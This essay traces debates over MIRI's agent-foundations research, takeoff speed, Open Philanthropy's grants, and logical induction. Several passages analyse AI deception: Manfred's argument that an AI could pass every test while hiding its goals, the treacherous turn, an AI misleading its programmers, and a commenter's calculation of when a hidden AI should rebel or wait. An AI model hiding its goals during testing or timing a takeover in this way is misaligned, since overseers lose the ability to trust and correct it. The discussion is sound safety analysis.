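The argument in *MIRI's Approach* has no step that requires a fast takeoff. Nobody knows how to write the diamond program, and this is equally true whether AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a week or in ten years. Two of Soares's remarks are weaker evidence that the argument is neutral about takeoff. He declined to make "strong claims about exactly how quickly" AI would reach superintelligence, which could be about either timelines or takeoff speed. Near the end he added that the results would be useful whatever design the first advanced AI had and however long it took to create, which is about timelines.

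In his answers on the Effective Altruism Forum that June, Soares said he "fairly strongly" expected a fast takeoff. He thought that an AI better than people at designing AI, with access to its own code and to new hardware, would almost inevitably improve itself rapidly. He was much less sure about timelines, with a 90 percent range of 5 to 80 years. He left fast takeoff out of his argument for the research even though he expected it, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that MIRI adopted the conceptual argument because it had lost faith in fast takeoff. But he didn't discuss whether the same work should come first in a slow takeoff, a question that someone who expects a fast one has little reason to ask.

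MIRI's statements of its basic premises changed in the same direction. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists the intelligence explosion first. *Four Background Claims* (2015), which Soares published three days before his essay on method, does not include it among its four premises. Those premises are that general intelligence exists, that AI could become much more intelligent than people, that its decisions would then shape the future, and that it won't be beneficial by default. Soares still mentioned speed when defending the third premise, writing that a machine better than people at science "could quickly gain" a decisive advantage. He considered the third premise the most uncertain of the four.

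Soares was more explicit in his 2016 replies. He wrote that MIRI's researchers mostly chose directions by imagining they were designing a safe AI on a Jupiter-sized computer and looking for where they got stuck. They mostly didn't work backwards from imagined disasters. He attributed most of his disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two questions, neither of which was takeoff speed: how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and how far basic research can influence which kind of AI people build first.

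### Whether trial and error brings back the single-shot framing

The second passage is harder to separate from takeoff speed. Soares wanted unusually high confidence in the safety of a superintelligent agent before anyone began testing it online, and wrote that "trial and error alone won't cut it." His example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One resulting circuit didn't use the capacitors that a human designer would have needed. Instead, the tracks on its circuit board acted as a radio receiver, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this. Soares concluded that testing is essential but not sufficient.

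The example shows that tests can leave out something important, which is true at any takeoff speed. But it doesn't show that people need to be confident before testing. If the circuit stopped working in a different room, its designers could find out why and try again. People know about the radio only because the experimenters used a real circuit. To conclude that confidence has to come first, Soares also needs the premise that a superintelligent agent could fail in a way nobody can correct.

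That premise is essentially the single-shot framing, so the passage does bring that framing back. It doesn't bring back fast takeoff, because a gradual takeoff also reaches a point at which AI could defeat everyone if it tried, as Carlsmith's definition allows. A slow takeoff gives people more time to test real systems before failure becomes fatal.

A slow takeoff might also help MIRI's own program. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a formal understanding of an AI has two parts. The first is knowing exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve, which people can work on now. The second is knowing why a particular practical system can be expected to solve it, which has to wait until such systems are being developed. A fast takeoff would leave very little time for the second part, however well researchers had done the first.

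### Testing safety on weaker systems

Cannell objected that safety could be tested long before AI is superintelligent, for instance on a population of a hundred childlike AIs. Developers could then copy the safest designs and keep checking them as the population grew larger and smarter.

Eli Sennesh, another commenter, replied that this works only if people can state safety properties that still hold when the system gets more computing resources. Soares endorsed that answer. Cannell also wanted a theory of how safety changes with scale, but he expected it to come from experiments that measured how altruistic the AIs were at each size. He doubted that guarantees were possible, and noted that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human populations either.

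The best reply came from a commenter called Manfred, who explained why the data could mislead. An AI that depends on people has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because they will delete it if it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a badly designed AI misbehaves in 5 percent of tests. It has only about a 0.6 percent chance of passing a hundred independent tests, so a clean record is strong evidence that the design is good. But if a badly designed AI understands its situation and behaves well in every test, it will pass all hundred, so a clean record is no evidence of a good design.

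Manfred's other reason doesn't require deception. A weak AI that wants stamps can do little except buy them. An AI as capable as a person could also take a job, steal money or buy a printing press, and a superintelligent one might try to turn the whole planet into stamps. While an AI has few options, many different preferences would produce the same harmless behavior, so tests at that stage can't distinguish between them.

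Cannell proposed running the AIs in a realistic simulation without letting them know they had creators. This would remove their reason to pretend, and they could face a much wider range of situations. Manfred thought this would work for self-driving cars but not for a superintelligence, because once it reached the real world it would notice whatever the simulation had left out and might then act very differently.

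Manfred's argument holds in a slow takeoff, but part of it is weaker. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, it gains only a few new options, and developers can see how it uses them before building the next. That doesn't help if an AI is hiding its goals, because it can wait through any number of small steps. Cannell conceded that people couldn't yet experiment on general AI and might have only limited time to do so, so theory would be useful if it could get ahead of practice. On his view, the value of theory does depend on takeoff speed, because a slow takeoff would allow more time for experiments.

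## The 2017 exchange with Open Philanthropy: would early failures give warning?

Cannell and Manfred had disagreed about whether people can learn much about strong AI systems from tests on weak ones. The answer mattered to Open Philanthropy in 2017 because it was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, wrote the case for HRAD as a short list of premises and estimated how likely the research was to help. A few months earlier, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, had also set out the case step by step. Their lists make it easier to find the premises that depend on takeoff speed.

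### Reasoning that nobody designed

MIRI recommended Taylor's post in its newsletter as an account of the key motivations for HRAD. Taylor distinguished top-level reasoning, which an AI's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which they don't. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, knew how it searched through possible moves and how it learned by playing against itself, but not what its neural network was doing when it suggested a move.

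Her argument is about consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to, as people do when they make plans that take years. It has five steps:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI develops in the usual way, this reasoning won't happen at the top level.
3. It will therefore happen in subsystems that the designers don't understand.
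4. Such a subsystem will probably have a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
5. The first systems capable of pivotal acts will therefore have the wrong goals, and this will cause a catastrophe.

*Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. For example, an AI might enable its makers to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The term originally covered catastrophes too, and some comments under Taylor's post use it that way. The fourth step is the worry about learned optimizers, which did not yet have that name.

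Taylor saw several ways to avoid the conclusion. People could do the long-range planning themselves and use AI only as a limited tool. They could hope that top-level reasoning would stay dominant, as it did in AlphaGo, whose search and training explain most of its strength. They could try to align systems whose important reasoning happens in subsystems, as Christiano wanted to do. Or they could try to discover what good consequentialist reasoning is, as HRAD did, and build AI on that basis. Taylor admitted that nobody had made a clean argument for approaching this through topics such as decision theory, and that the choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly.

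Taylor had described MIRI as believing that good reasoning has a simple core that matters a great deal for making AI capable. Soares agreed that good reasoning probably has a short description, and thought that people who knew it could build AI whose important reasoning people could inspect. But he didn't assume that anyone needed to know it to build a powerful AI. He would have been less worried if that knowledge were necessary, presumably because nobody could then build a dangerous system before someone had worked it out. He expected people to find ways to build extremely capable systems without understanding them, and expected those systems to be much harder to align.

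### One powerful system or many

Taylor's steps include nothing about how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff matters mainly to the claim that systems with the wrong goals will cause a catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher whose conversation with Taylor had led to the post, questioned that claim. He thought a catastrophe was quite likely if the systems were extremely powerful, but less likely if they were only modestly powerful.

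Cotton-Barratt was most skeptical of the first step. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves in the game but not about consequences in the physical world, and he expected the first systems capable of pivotal acts to have similar limits. He also pointed out that there might never be a single system capable of a pivotal act. There might instead be many systems, each with a different wrong goal. He wasn't sure this had to end in catastrophe, though he wasn't comfortable with the prospect.

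The reply, almost certainly from Taylor, conceded that pivotal acts "mostly make sense in the context of local takeoff." If takeoff isn't local, a main concern is that AI systems with the wrong goals will find a way to cooperate with each other.

Taylor's original argument assumes that one system gets far ahead of the rest, which is more likely in a fast takeoff but could happen in a slow one. The argument can drop this assumption by using Carlsmith's later definition of the critical moment, which allows for many systems that could disempower people together. It must then assume instead that systems with different goals would cooperate well enough to do this, and Taylor didn't defend that assumption. The steps about hidden reasoning and random goals are the same in both versions and don't depend on takeoff.

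### What the reviewers thought of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy had been skeptical of MIRI's research since 2016, when it asked MIRI for its best recent results and MIRI chose five. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei reviewed the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey assessed it. Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, about what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

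The main exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on the problem of programs that approve their own successors. They used HOL, a computer system for checking proofs, to build a version of the method that lets an agent trust a successor for κ − 1 steps. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert explains how it works. A program that must go through n rounds of checking new versions of itself has to assume that n extremely large infinite sets exist. If the system can prove a statement by assuming that n of these sets exist, the statement is true provided that n + 1 of them exist.

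The expert called the paper an important milestone and guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. But Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet tried the method on an actual program that updates itself. Before the reviews, Soares had estimated only a 10 percent chance that outside reviewers would consider the paper good.

Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the paper, though impressive, mattered for safety. One expected AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, and felt "really unexcited" about the paper as safety research. The other shared some of this skepticism but thought the question was still open, and rated the paper about as promising as other safety research. Soares agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he replied that rules of thumb approximate something, and probably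 won't work well if the thing they approximate wouldn't work.

The advisers strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That objection is about timelines and AI design, and it applies equally to a fast or slow takeoff. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

Critics have questioned the choice of reviewers. One commenter on Dewey's post noted that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favored alignment methods based on it, and that two of them worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Richard Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, complained in *What just happened* (2026) that Dewey had deferred to the taste of researchers who didn't yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. That may fairly describe some of the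 outside academics, but Dewey gave the most weight to the four advisers, who he thought did understand why alignment matters. The commenter's worry that these advisers shared a blind spot is harder to dismiss.

### Dewey's estimates

Dewey had talked with MIRI's researchers many times, often without getting a clear explanation of why they thought HRAD was necessary. Open Philanthropy spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed versions of the case, but these didn't seem to capture MIRI's views and didn't persuade him. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), he settled for a simpler version.

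The argument assumes that advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and that people won't be able to intervene in many plausible systems once they become capable enough. It holds that people without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes in designing an AI, and that even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. Researchers should therefore begin by finding such a description. Dewey saw this as a case for basic science, where dissatisfaction with a missing explanation has often led to important discoveries. His examples included Maxwell, Einstein and Turing.

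This is very close to what Soares called deconfusion the following year, and none of its premises concerns takeoff speed. The claim that people will lose the ability to intervene is part of the single-shot framing, and Dewey accepted it for certain systems. He also agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He disagreed with MIRI about whether HRAD would produce a description that anyone could use.

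Dewey thought there was about a 20 percent chance that HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI, if the research became highly mature and little other alignment research took place. He had found no case in which a complete formal description of an AI had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. The most he could say for AIXI, the obvious candidate, was that two accomplished machine learning researchers found it inspiring. He also worried that practical approximations would lose the properties that made a formal description attractive. He would have expected a very promising approach to have more strong advocates among AI researchers than HRAD had.

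Soares replied in the comments that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's work, which he had also cited to Cannell, were better examples of useful theory.

Another commenter, Kaj, suggested comparing HRAD to temporal logic, which programmers use for software in which several processes share data. Such processes can easily corrupt the data or end up waiting for each other forever. Temporal logic lets programmers state requirements precisely, for example that any process that requests a resource will eventually get it. The logic doesn't describe the whole program, but it helps them design one that meets the requirement. HRAD could similarly help without describing a complete AI, though programmers already knew which failures they wanted temporal logic to prevent.

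None of these reasons for the 20 percent estimate depends on takeoff speed. Dewey lowered it to about 10 percent when he took other alignment research into account. He was roughly 75 percent confident, based heavily on Christiano's work, that training AI to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising. If people would endorse every step of an AI's reasoning, it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps they would endorse. An AI could also learn to consult people in unfamiliar situations. Christiano compared good behavior to a huge crater that an AI only has to land in. He argued that an AI anywhere inside it will ask its users what to do and won't manipulate them, which will eventually lead it to the right behavior.

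A commenter worried that Christiano's approach seemed better only because fewer people had looked for its flaws. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticize, since he was already writing code, and that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems. For example, ideal methods of learning from data have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning.

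Dewey still thought Open Philanthropy should fund some HRAD work, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it and funding it would help show whether it was more important than it seemed. That argument holds at any takeoff speed, but it justifies only a modest program. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size.

### Warnings from weaker systems

Dewey's most relevant objection was that even if missing theory would cause unforeseen failures, as MIRI argued, there was a good chance that some of them would appear in earlier, weaker systems. Researchers trying to align advanced AI could then notice these failures, recognize that they needed better theory, and start work on it.

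Dewey was careful not to promise that early failures would give enough warning. They might be too rare, come too late, or not point clearly enough to the theory. He was also fairly sure that some failures wouldn't appear in weaker systems, such as the treacherous turn, philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well while it is weak and turning on people once it is strong enough to succeed. Dewey claimed only that, more likely than not, some informative failures would happen before AI became extremely powerful.

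Gradual progress makes an early warning more likely, because people build and study more systems along the way, and it gives them more time to respond. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each generation of AI has a 20 percent chance of failing in a way that reveals the missing theory. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one warning is about 89 percent. If takeoff is so fast that there is only one such generation before AI is too powerful to correct, the chance is 20 percent, and researchers might have only weeks to respond.

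Dewey didn't state this assumption, but a commenter called Tobias did. Tobias thought HRAD was more promising if a sudden takeoff left people only one try than if gradual progress let them try several approaches and deal with problems as they arose. Tobias considered a sudden takeoff unlikely and so preferred other research.

Dewey didn't accept that needing to succeed at the first attempt would favor HRAD. He worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would add risk, and he preferred to build AI that lets people correct it. A reader who expected a fast takeoff but otherwise agreed with him would have little reason to put the chance that HRAD helps above 20 percent, his estimate if there were almost no competing research. On these estimates, takeoff speed could at most double the chance that the work helps.

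Another commenter answered Tobias that an AI might hide its goals even in a slow takeoff, for much the same reasons that Manfred had given in 2015. The next reply was that hiding makes sense only if the AI expects to win later. A slow takeoff would probably produce many AIs, and a rival might take over first. Suppose that 20 equally capable AIs each want to take over and one of them is sure to succeed eventually. An AI that waits has a 5 percent chance of being that one, so it should try now if an attempt today would have an 8 percent chance of success. Such attempts would fail 92 percent of the time, and people would learn from the failures that something was wrong. The person who made this argument also suggested explaining to AIs when it would be rational for them to rebel, so that the dangerous ones would reveal themselves while they were still weak.

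A further reply pointed out that some AIs would wait anyway. Suppose an AI has one chance in a billion of eventually taking over, but values that outcome a hundred billion times as much as anything it could gain by acting early. On average, waiting is worth a hundred times as much to it as acting early. So having many AIs would expose some with bad goals, but the most ambitious could stay hidden.

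### Soares on small mistakes

Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but changed the premise about minor mistakes. In his version, many mistakes that seem small early in the design of an AI make the finished system extremely difficult to align. He expected any large program to have plenty of trivial flaws, and he didn't think an AI's code had to be bug-free or proven safe before anyone ran it.

Soares's example was a decision about the C programming language in the early 1970s. A program can keep track of where a piece of text ends by storing the length at the beginning or by putting a special "null" character at the end. C's designers chose the null character. A program that copies such text may not know beforehand how long it is, and if the text is too long for the space set aside, the copy can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can use this to take control of a computer.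 In 2017, more than 40 years later, Soares described the choice as a major source of security flaws.

Soares also expected most failures to be visible. He thought the most likely result of a serious flaw was that the AI wouldn't work. Another likely result was an AI so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. If a team that cared about safety asked him how its project would probably fail, he would say that it might be unable to build general AI at all, or that it might easily see that its AI was misaligned but be unable to fix it in any reasonable amount of time.

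Soares largely agreed with Dewey that there would be warnings, but he doubted that people could act on them. He thought that learning how to direct an AI's thinking at the right problems in the right way would be especially hard late in development. Developers who hadn't learned this beforehand would have to make many important design decisions by guesswork and trial and error.

He also put less emphasis than Dewey on unforeseen failures. He wrote that MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to handle it, not to prevent one particular accident. When Dewey asked for examples of failures that MIRI did foresee, a reply on MIRI's behalf listed several. An AI might pursue a measure that matches what people want while the AI is weak but stops matching when it becomes powerful. Or it might have a reason to mislead its programmers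 if they would interfere with its goal.

### Whether the reply needs a fast takeoff

The C example applies whether takeoff is fast or slow. Programmers have had decades of warnings about the null character, but so much software relies on it that they can't easily remove it. Similarly, developers in a slow takeoff might see the consequences of a bad design years before AI becomes dangerous and still be unable to change it in time.

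Soares's reply depends on takeoff being shorter than the time needed to develop the missing theory. MIRI had worked full time on technical research since 2013, and most of its problems were still open in 2017. If a clear warning comes at the start of a four-year takeoff and the theory takes 15 years to develop, researchers who wait for the warning will finish 11 years too late. They would also be late in a ten-year takeoff, so the reply doesn't require AI to become superhuman in days or months. It would fail if a clear warning brought in enough researchers to finish the theory in two or three years, or if developers could fix the problem with an ordinary patch.

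But a team that can see its AI is misaligned can decline to deploy it. A visible failure becomes a catastrophe only if the team deploys the AI anyway, or if somebody else builds a dangerous one while the team is looking for a solution. So for the reply to work, Soares also has to assume that developers can't hold off until they find a solution, perhaps because of competition. This is at least as plausible in a slow takeoff, which gives rivals more time to catch up. The C example doesn't support this assumption, because C's flaws have been expensive but people have been able to live with them.

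The hidden failures on MIRI's list don't depend on takeoff speed either, since an AI could mislead its programmers in a slow takeoff too. But Dewey had already made an exception for such failures, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how much of the danger comes from them. Soares can't base his whole argument on hidden failures, because he expected the most likely failures to be easy to see.

His concern about early design choices implies a different deadline. In *MIRI update and fundraising case* (Soares, 2016), he compared alignable AI designs to a small target in a very large space. He thought the most important thing an additional alignment researcher could do was help ensure that the first generally intelligent systems fell inside that target. This requires influencing the design before developers commit to it, which could be years before takeoff begins. Developers have since committed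 heavily to deep learning. If that was the wrong choice, a slow takeoff would give them a better chance to change it than a fast one, so on this point MIRI should prefer a slow takeoff.

Experience since 2017 gives some support to both sides. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also done better on several measures of alignment, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes. Developers still haven't fully solved adversarial robustness, which means getting a model to behave properly even when someone is trying to make it fail. As Dewey expected, this problem is visible in systems that people can still correct, but as Soares feared, years of warnings haven't been enough to fix it. For either man's argument to treat this as a warning about HRAD, the missing piece would have to be a theory of agents, and that is much less clear.

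A few months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant to MIRI, $3.75 million over three years, which MIRI announced in November in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine learning researcher. Logical induction is MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy also worried less than before that a large grant would look like an endorsement. It was still skeptical of MIRI's research on balance because of its advisers' arguments, but it was now more confident that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. None of its stated reasons depended on takeoff speed.

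## The 2018 statement of the argument, and logical induction as its example

In November 2018, Nate Soares published an update, written with other MIRI staff, that named deconfusion and set out the argument for it. A leading example was logical induction, the result that had done much to raise Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI in 2017. Soares also used the update to appeal for engineers and explain why MIRI would keep most new results private.

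Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who wrote that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" without the concept of deconfusion. Soares agreed that MIRI's strategy made little sense without it. So by 2018 MIRI's case for its research depended on deconfusion, which had been one justification among several when Yudkowsky brought up chess in 2013.

### What deconfusion means

Soares defined deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." His first example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty, he was no longer confused, though he was a worse mathematician than they were, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked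 out after their time.

Cantor's idea was that two collections have the same size if their members pair off with none left over. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on pair off with 9, 10, 11 and so on, so adding eight members to an infinite collection doesn't change its size. But if you start with 1, 2, 3 and so on, removing every number above 8 leaves eight numbers, while removing all of them leaves none, even though by Cantor's definition you removed equally many both times. So "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, and a student can learn this in an afternoon.

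It matters to the argument that a student can learn it so quickly, because MIRI's researchers didn't expect to build advanced AI themselves and hoped to give better concepts to whoever did. Soares's model for this was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of phenomena using intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed those intuitions in three lines, which other physicists could then build on.

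Soares thought discussion of AI risk had already improved in this way. In 1998, serious people still dismissed the danger of AI by saying "we could just unplug it." By 2018, a 14-year-old could get past that argument by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### The argument in steps

Soares didn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Smarter-than-human AI will one day bring enormous optimization to bear on the world.
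2. The more powerful the optimization, the more precisely people need to aim it.
3. Today's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" can't support that precision, even when the people using them care a lot about safety.
4. People can build such AI without better concepts, just as evolution built human brains without understanding anything.
5. So researchers need to work out better concepts on purpose, before such AI arrives.

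The fourth premise restates Soares's earlier worry that people could build extremely capable AI without understanding it. Evolution produced human minds by trial and error, also without understanding them, and people's use of birth control shows that such minds can have goals of their own. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* makes a similar point about people who try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics.

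A gap remains between the fourth premise and the conclusion. AI developers might develop better concepts even if they don't need them, because understanding a system usually helps in improving it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that ordinary AI research won't produce these concepts in time.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which Soares supported mainly by describing his own confusion. He said that if pressed to explain what he meant by "optimization," he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. As another example, nobody expects Deep Blue or AlphaGo to take over the world, partly because they reason only about a board game, and some of the hard problems seem to begin only when an AI reasons about the real world. But it is unclear what reasoning about the real world means. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is somehow doing it,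 even though his beliefs are mostly false, while a chess program is not. Soares suspected that even his questions about this were confused. In his view, people couldn't yet name the alignment problem precisely, and naming it would be a large part of solving it.

This shows that the concepts are unclear, but not that they are too unclear for the job. People often use ideas successfully before they can define them. Soares listed Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of calculus in the 1820s as an example of deconfusion. But in 1758, astronomers used the old, confused calculus to predict when Halley's comet would next pass the Sun, to within about a month. They could do this partly because they had centuries of observations to check their methods against. The third premise is more convincing for a task that people can't practice.

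John Maxwell, a reader, thought MIRI had caused some of the confusion itself. Maxwell was commenting on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, a LessWrong post that links to the update. In machine learning, Maxwell pointed out, "optimization" nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used the word for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and Maxwell thought the two meanings had little in common. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't resolve Soares's worry. Evolution is roughly a search of the mathematical kind, and it produced animals that change their surroundings to suit their preferences. Soares wanted to know when a search will produce such an agent, and what that agent will want.

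### Why Garrabrant wouldn't name the accidents

In 2017, Dewey asked which failures MIRI foresaw and received a list. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote the *Embedded Agency* series, took a different approach in its closing essay, *Embedded Curiosities*. He wrote that he usually wasn't trying to connect a research problem to a specific way that AI might fail. He didn't imagine a future AI causing a disaster by being "too Bayesian," nor did he expect anyone to write one in second-order logic.

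Garrabrant's reason for concern was more general. The standard concepts of agency work for an agent outside its environment but fail for one inside it, which suggests that they are the wrong basic concepts. Developers who still use them when they build powerful optimizers will be in a bad position. Garrabrant also supplied the premise missing from Soares's argument. He thought researchers were unlikely to work most of this out just by trying to make AI more capable, and he again supported this by pointing out that evolution had managed without understanding.

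Evolution shows that a search can produce intelligence without understanding it, but that comparison is weak here because AI developers, unlike evolution, are capable of understanding and often want it. Garrabrant acknowledged that the arguments about whether AI safety needs particular conceptual insights are long. He didn't go into them, and presented the problems as intellectual puzzles instead. Curiosity wasn't his ultimate reason for working on the problems, but he thought it was a useful check, because people who think only about practical impact are tempted to rely on doubtful premises to reach a conclusion sooner.

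Garrabrant's position makes the argument depend less on any one account of how AI develops, including one in which it improves overnight, but it also makes it hard to tell which confusions matter. A prediction of a particular accident can turn out to be wrong, but someone who says only that developers have the wrong concepts needs another way to show that a new concept is better. Logical induction is the best example MIRI had.

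### The probability of a digit nobody has computed

Consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't looked it up would sensibly give this a probability of about 10 percent, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer. One of its rules is:

if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

If the digit is a 7, the claim follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it in the logician's sense. By the rule, anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit isn't a 7, similar reasoning makes the probability zero. The theory therefore permits only one answer, and finding it requires a computation that nobody has done.

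The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a version of one repair, which is to ignore an implication until someone has proved it. But this makes almost any answer acceptable in the meantime, so 97 percent is as good as 10 percent. Being right eventually isn't enough either. A program could give every claim a probability of zero, search for proofs, and raise a claim's probability to one when it finds a proof. It would end up certain of every theorem, but it would be useless for any claim it hadn't proved yet.

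So people knew roughly what answer they wanted but had no theory that gave it. They couldn't even say what would count as a satisfactory theory, and instead drew up lists of things a good reasoner should do.

### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a solution that treats probabilities as prices. It can be pictured as a hypothetical market that opens once a day and sells a share in every mathematical claim. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 percent. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes more results each day. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The goal is for the market to reach sensible prices before the proofs come out.

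The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader sees all the prices so far and places orders to buy and sell. On day n, it can run for at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, which is the usual definition of an efficient program.

Suppose the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover publishes a proof on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then. After that, each of its shares is worth a dollar. After 1,000 days it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. This trader exploits the market because it makes unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

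In general, let Tᵢ be the trader's orders on day i, counting both the shares and the cash. Let a world W be a way of labeling every claim true or false that fits basic logic and everything the theorem prover has published so far. The trader exploits the market if the values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), over every day n and every world W still possible on day n,

have a lower limit but no upper limit. The lower limit excludes gamblers. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 and then 1,000. It wins every time, but its possible losses grow without limit, so this doesn't count as exploitation.

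Traders can exploit inconsistent prices, and so correct them, without knowing which claims are true or even what they are about. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two claims holds but never determines which. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run one. Their algorithm works through a list of all the efficient traders, adding one each day, and runs copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It weights the orders from trader k's copy with a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b), then combines all the weighted orders into one giant trader. With these weights, the copies can never lose more than $2 in total, so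 if any one trader could make unlimited profits, the giant trader could too. Each day the algorithm works out how the giant trader would respond to different prices, and chooses prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing in any world. This prevents the giant trader, and therefore every efficient trader, from exploiting the market.

Such prices might not exist without one restriction. The claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents" is true at 40 cents, so everyone should buy, and false at 60 cents, so everyone should sell. A trader who buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at any other could trade profitably at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do nothing at some price in between. For paradoxical claims like this one, the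 inductor's prices approach 50 cents until no efficient trader can tell whether they are above or below it.

### What a logical inductor guarantees

The criterion is only about trading, but it leads to sensible beliefs. If prices have a flaw that an efficient program can detect, some trader can make money from it, so the flaw can't last forever. For example, the price of each claim must eventually settle. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40, sell it at 60, and repeat this forever. Once prices settle, they also follow the ordinary rules of probability.

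The inductor treats the digits of π similarly. Suppose the market kept charging 15 cents for claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7." About one such claim in ten is true, so a trader who sold the shares would collect 15 cents on each and pay out 10 cents on average. The market can only avoid this loss if the price approaches 10 cents, as long as no efficient method can predict the digits. The inductor's probability for these claims therefore approaches 10%, the answer that ordinary probability theory ruled out.

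The inductor can also assign high prices to true claims long before the theorem prover proves them. Suppose an efficient program can list true claims whose proofs take longer and longer to find, with the first taking a day, the second ten days and the third a hundred. At that rate, the tenth proof takes a billion days. Even so, the inductor's price for claim n on day n approaches a dollar as n grows. It learns that claims on this list are true, much as a mathematician comes to trust a pattern before proving it.

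The inductor also learns to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a claim a probability of at least 95 percent, it gives the claim a probability of at least 95 percent now. This is relevant to the Löbian obstacle, which arose because an agent reasoning by proof couldn't trust its own proof system. A logical inductor avoids the paradoxes by being slightly uncertain. But it forms beliefs and doesn't choose actions, so this doesn't solve the problem of building a trustworthy successor.

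*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, lists twelve requirements that people had proposed for reasoning of this kind. The researchers designed logical inductors to meet only two: a computer can calculate the probabilities, and nobody can exploit them in practice. The other ten followed from those two. I think this is the best evidence that they found a real concept and not just a clever construction, because a construction built only to satisfy the list would have needed a separate feature for each requirement.

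### What became clearer and what didn't

The algorithm is too slow for anyone to use. Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal" and wrote that they didn't intend it for practical use. The guarantees also don't specify when they take effect. The researchers proved that no program can calculate how long the inductor will take to become nearly certain of any given theorem. Such a program would let you find out whether any claim has a proof, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that for every claim.

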